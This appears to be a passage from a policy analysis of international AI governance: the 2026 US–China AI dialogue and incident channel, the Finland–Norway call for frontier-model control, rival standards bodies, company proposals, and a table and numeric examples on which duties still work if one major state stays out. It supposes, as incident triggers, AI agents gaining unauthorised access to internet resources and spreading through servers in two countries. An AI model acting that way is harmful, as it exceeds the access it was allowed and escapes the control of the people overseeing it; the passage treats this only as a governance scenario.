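The United States and China have begun with much less than equivalence. In September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both that version and the one from China's State Council. In both, the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither version requires a government to adopt a safety rule.

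The two governments announced their talks under different names, the Americans as a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese as an "AI Dialogue". President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, which is broader than the smarter-than-human systems that the MIRI draft would prohibit. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. The two sides can exchange views without agreeing on a name, but a duty to report "super intelligence incidents" would need a definition that both accepted.

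The channel also needs domestic rules in each country. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their leading AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other and appoint technical staff to do it. As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal reporting requirement of this kind. If a company reported an incident only to California, the federal government might have nothing to pass on to China.

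Experts disagree about what should trigger a notice. Triolo suggests a notice whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test if it reached systems in the other country, but might not meet Chan's. Triolo's wider trigger would give earlier warning, but could also produce so many notices that officials stopped treating them as urgent.

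On 10 November, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

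Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for better coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Chinese state media reports cited in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

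Bessent described a more specific understanding. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The Chinese account that Rediff cites mentions only human control in general, so the more specific promise rests on an American official's description. The word "major" could also exclude many military actions.

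Trump said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards. When an interviewer asked what these would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he also said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it. He could accept an incident channel without contradicting this, but he could hardly accept an international ceiling on training.

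The talks have at least survived a trade dispute. The United States tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting and China threatened countermeasures, yet both leaders still discussed AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit might be close to the most the relationship could support. He argued that China was close enough behind the United States to believe it could catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

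### Other proposals for common standards

A larger group of governments has asked for more. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries included common-law states such as Australia and Singapore, civil-law states such as Germany and Spain, and Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, whose legal systems draw on Islamic law.

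The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that UN secretary-general António Guterres welcomed the initiative.

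These proposals would leave each government much freedom. The Call does not propose a ceiling, a licence to train or a trade penalty, and its testing duty applies before deployment but after the main training run. An institution that convened states could require them to discuss a dangerous model, but not to stop its developer. The Call is not binding and does not specify the capability thresholds.

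Its main weakness is who did not sign. The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the original list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The signatories include the Netherlands, whose chip-making machines every leading manufacturer needs, and the Emirates, which want to host large data centres. But most frontier developers are in the United States and China. The signatories could set up shared reporting among themselves, but they would learn about most frontier incidents only from the press or from companies that chose to tell them.

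In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced China's proposal for a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. He emphasised spreading the benefits of AI to developing countries. China wants members to align their development strategies, governance rules and technical standards more closely while respecting differences in national policy. This approach is close to coexistence, and it addresses the fear that safety rules are a means of containing China.

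The organisation could be valuable to countries that lack computing power or trained regulators. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). But few of these countries are likely to train frontier models soon, so an agreement among them would have little effect on the most dangerous training runs. A second body could also write technical standards that conflict with those of Western institutions. Developers would then have two ways of counting the same compute, unless the two bodies agreed on a single method.

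In September 2026 OpenAI called for common technical standards without licences. A technical standard might specify how to run a test or record an incident, whereas a licence lets a government decide whether a developer may proceed. Technical standards would fit easily into different legal systems, since the EU could put them in a regulation and China in an approval procedure. With no licences, OpenAI would also avoid the risk of a refusal. Two governments can learn from a common test that a model is dangerous, but neither can act on the result unless its own law lets it stop the developer.

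Other AI companies have proposed stronger powers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a plan from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that AI companies would fund and the US government would back. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the US. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency that could block unsafe models.

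Hassabis would apply the tests to models from any country but does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit theirs. Some Chinese developers let anyone download their models, so they may not need formal access to the American market. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits by December 2026. Their requests remove one source of opposition in Washington but do not commit the American or Chinese government to a common rule.

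### If one major state goes ahead

The possible duties differ in how much they still achieve when a major state stays out.

| Duty | What the parties must share | Effect if one major state stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents | A trigger and a contact point | The others still warn one another but miss that state's incidents |
| Common measurement of compute | Counting rules | The others can still compare their own runs |
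| Exchange of testing methods | Descriptions of the tests | The others still learn from one another |
| Independent assessment before training | A threshold, and what follows from a bad result | The risk falls only where the duty applies, and the outsider gains time |
| Limits on publishing model weights | A list or test of restricted models | Anyone can download the outsider's models |
| Ceiling or pause | A limit and a way to verify it | The outsider's runs remain dangerous, and the others fall behind |

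States with very different legal systems can agree to notify each other of incidents because a warning is useful whatever the recipient's laws are. Suppose that AI agents from a laboratory in state A are spreading through servers in states A and B. A gains 3 if B shuts down the affected servers quickly and loses 2 through embarrassment, so it sends the warning. But if the notice would also reveal a secret about A's best model, A would lose another 4 and do better to stay silent. The two states could avoid this by requiring only the time of the incident, the systems affected and the immediate danger, not how the model works. Triolo likewise expects that how long the US–China channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

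Shared measurement is even more stable, because a government can use a common method of counting compute without revealing the results or limiting anyone, and it gains little by using a different method. Testing methods are also fairly easy to exchange, as safety institutes have done through joint tests. Governments may withhold their most sensitive tests, such as those on biological weapons, because a description of the test could help someone build a weapon.

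Assessment before training is a harder case. Suppose that frontier developers in each of two states have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that assessments would halve that chance. If neither state requires them, the total risk is about 4%. It falls to about 3% if one state does and about 2% if both do. A state that acts alone therefore gets half of the possible benefit. It might accept a delay of a few weeks for that, but not if it thought the delay would make it lose the lead.

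A ceiling is much less attractive to a state that would have to observe it alone. If A stopped frontier training, the risk would fall by no more than it would if both states required assessments, and A would lose its lead and the models it would have trained. The 2% risk from B would remain, and B's developers might be less careful without a competitor to catch their mistakes, or more careful without a competitor to beat. States that observed a ceiling could agree on every detail and still have no control over the training run that worried them most.
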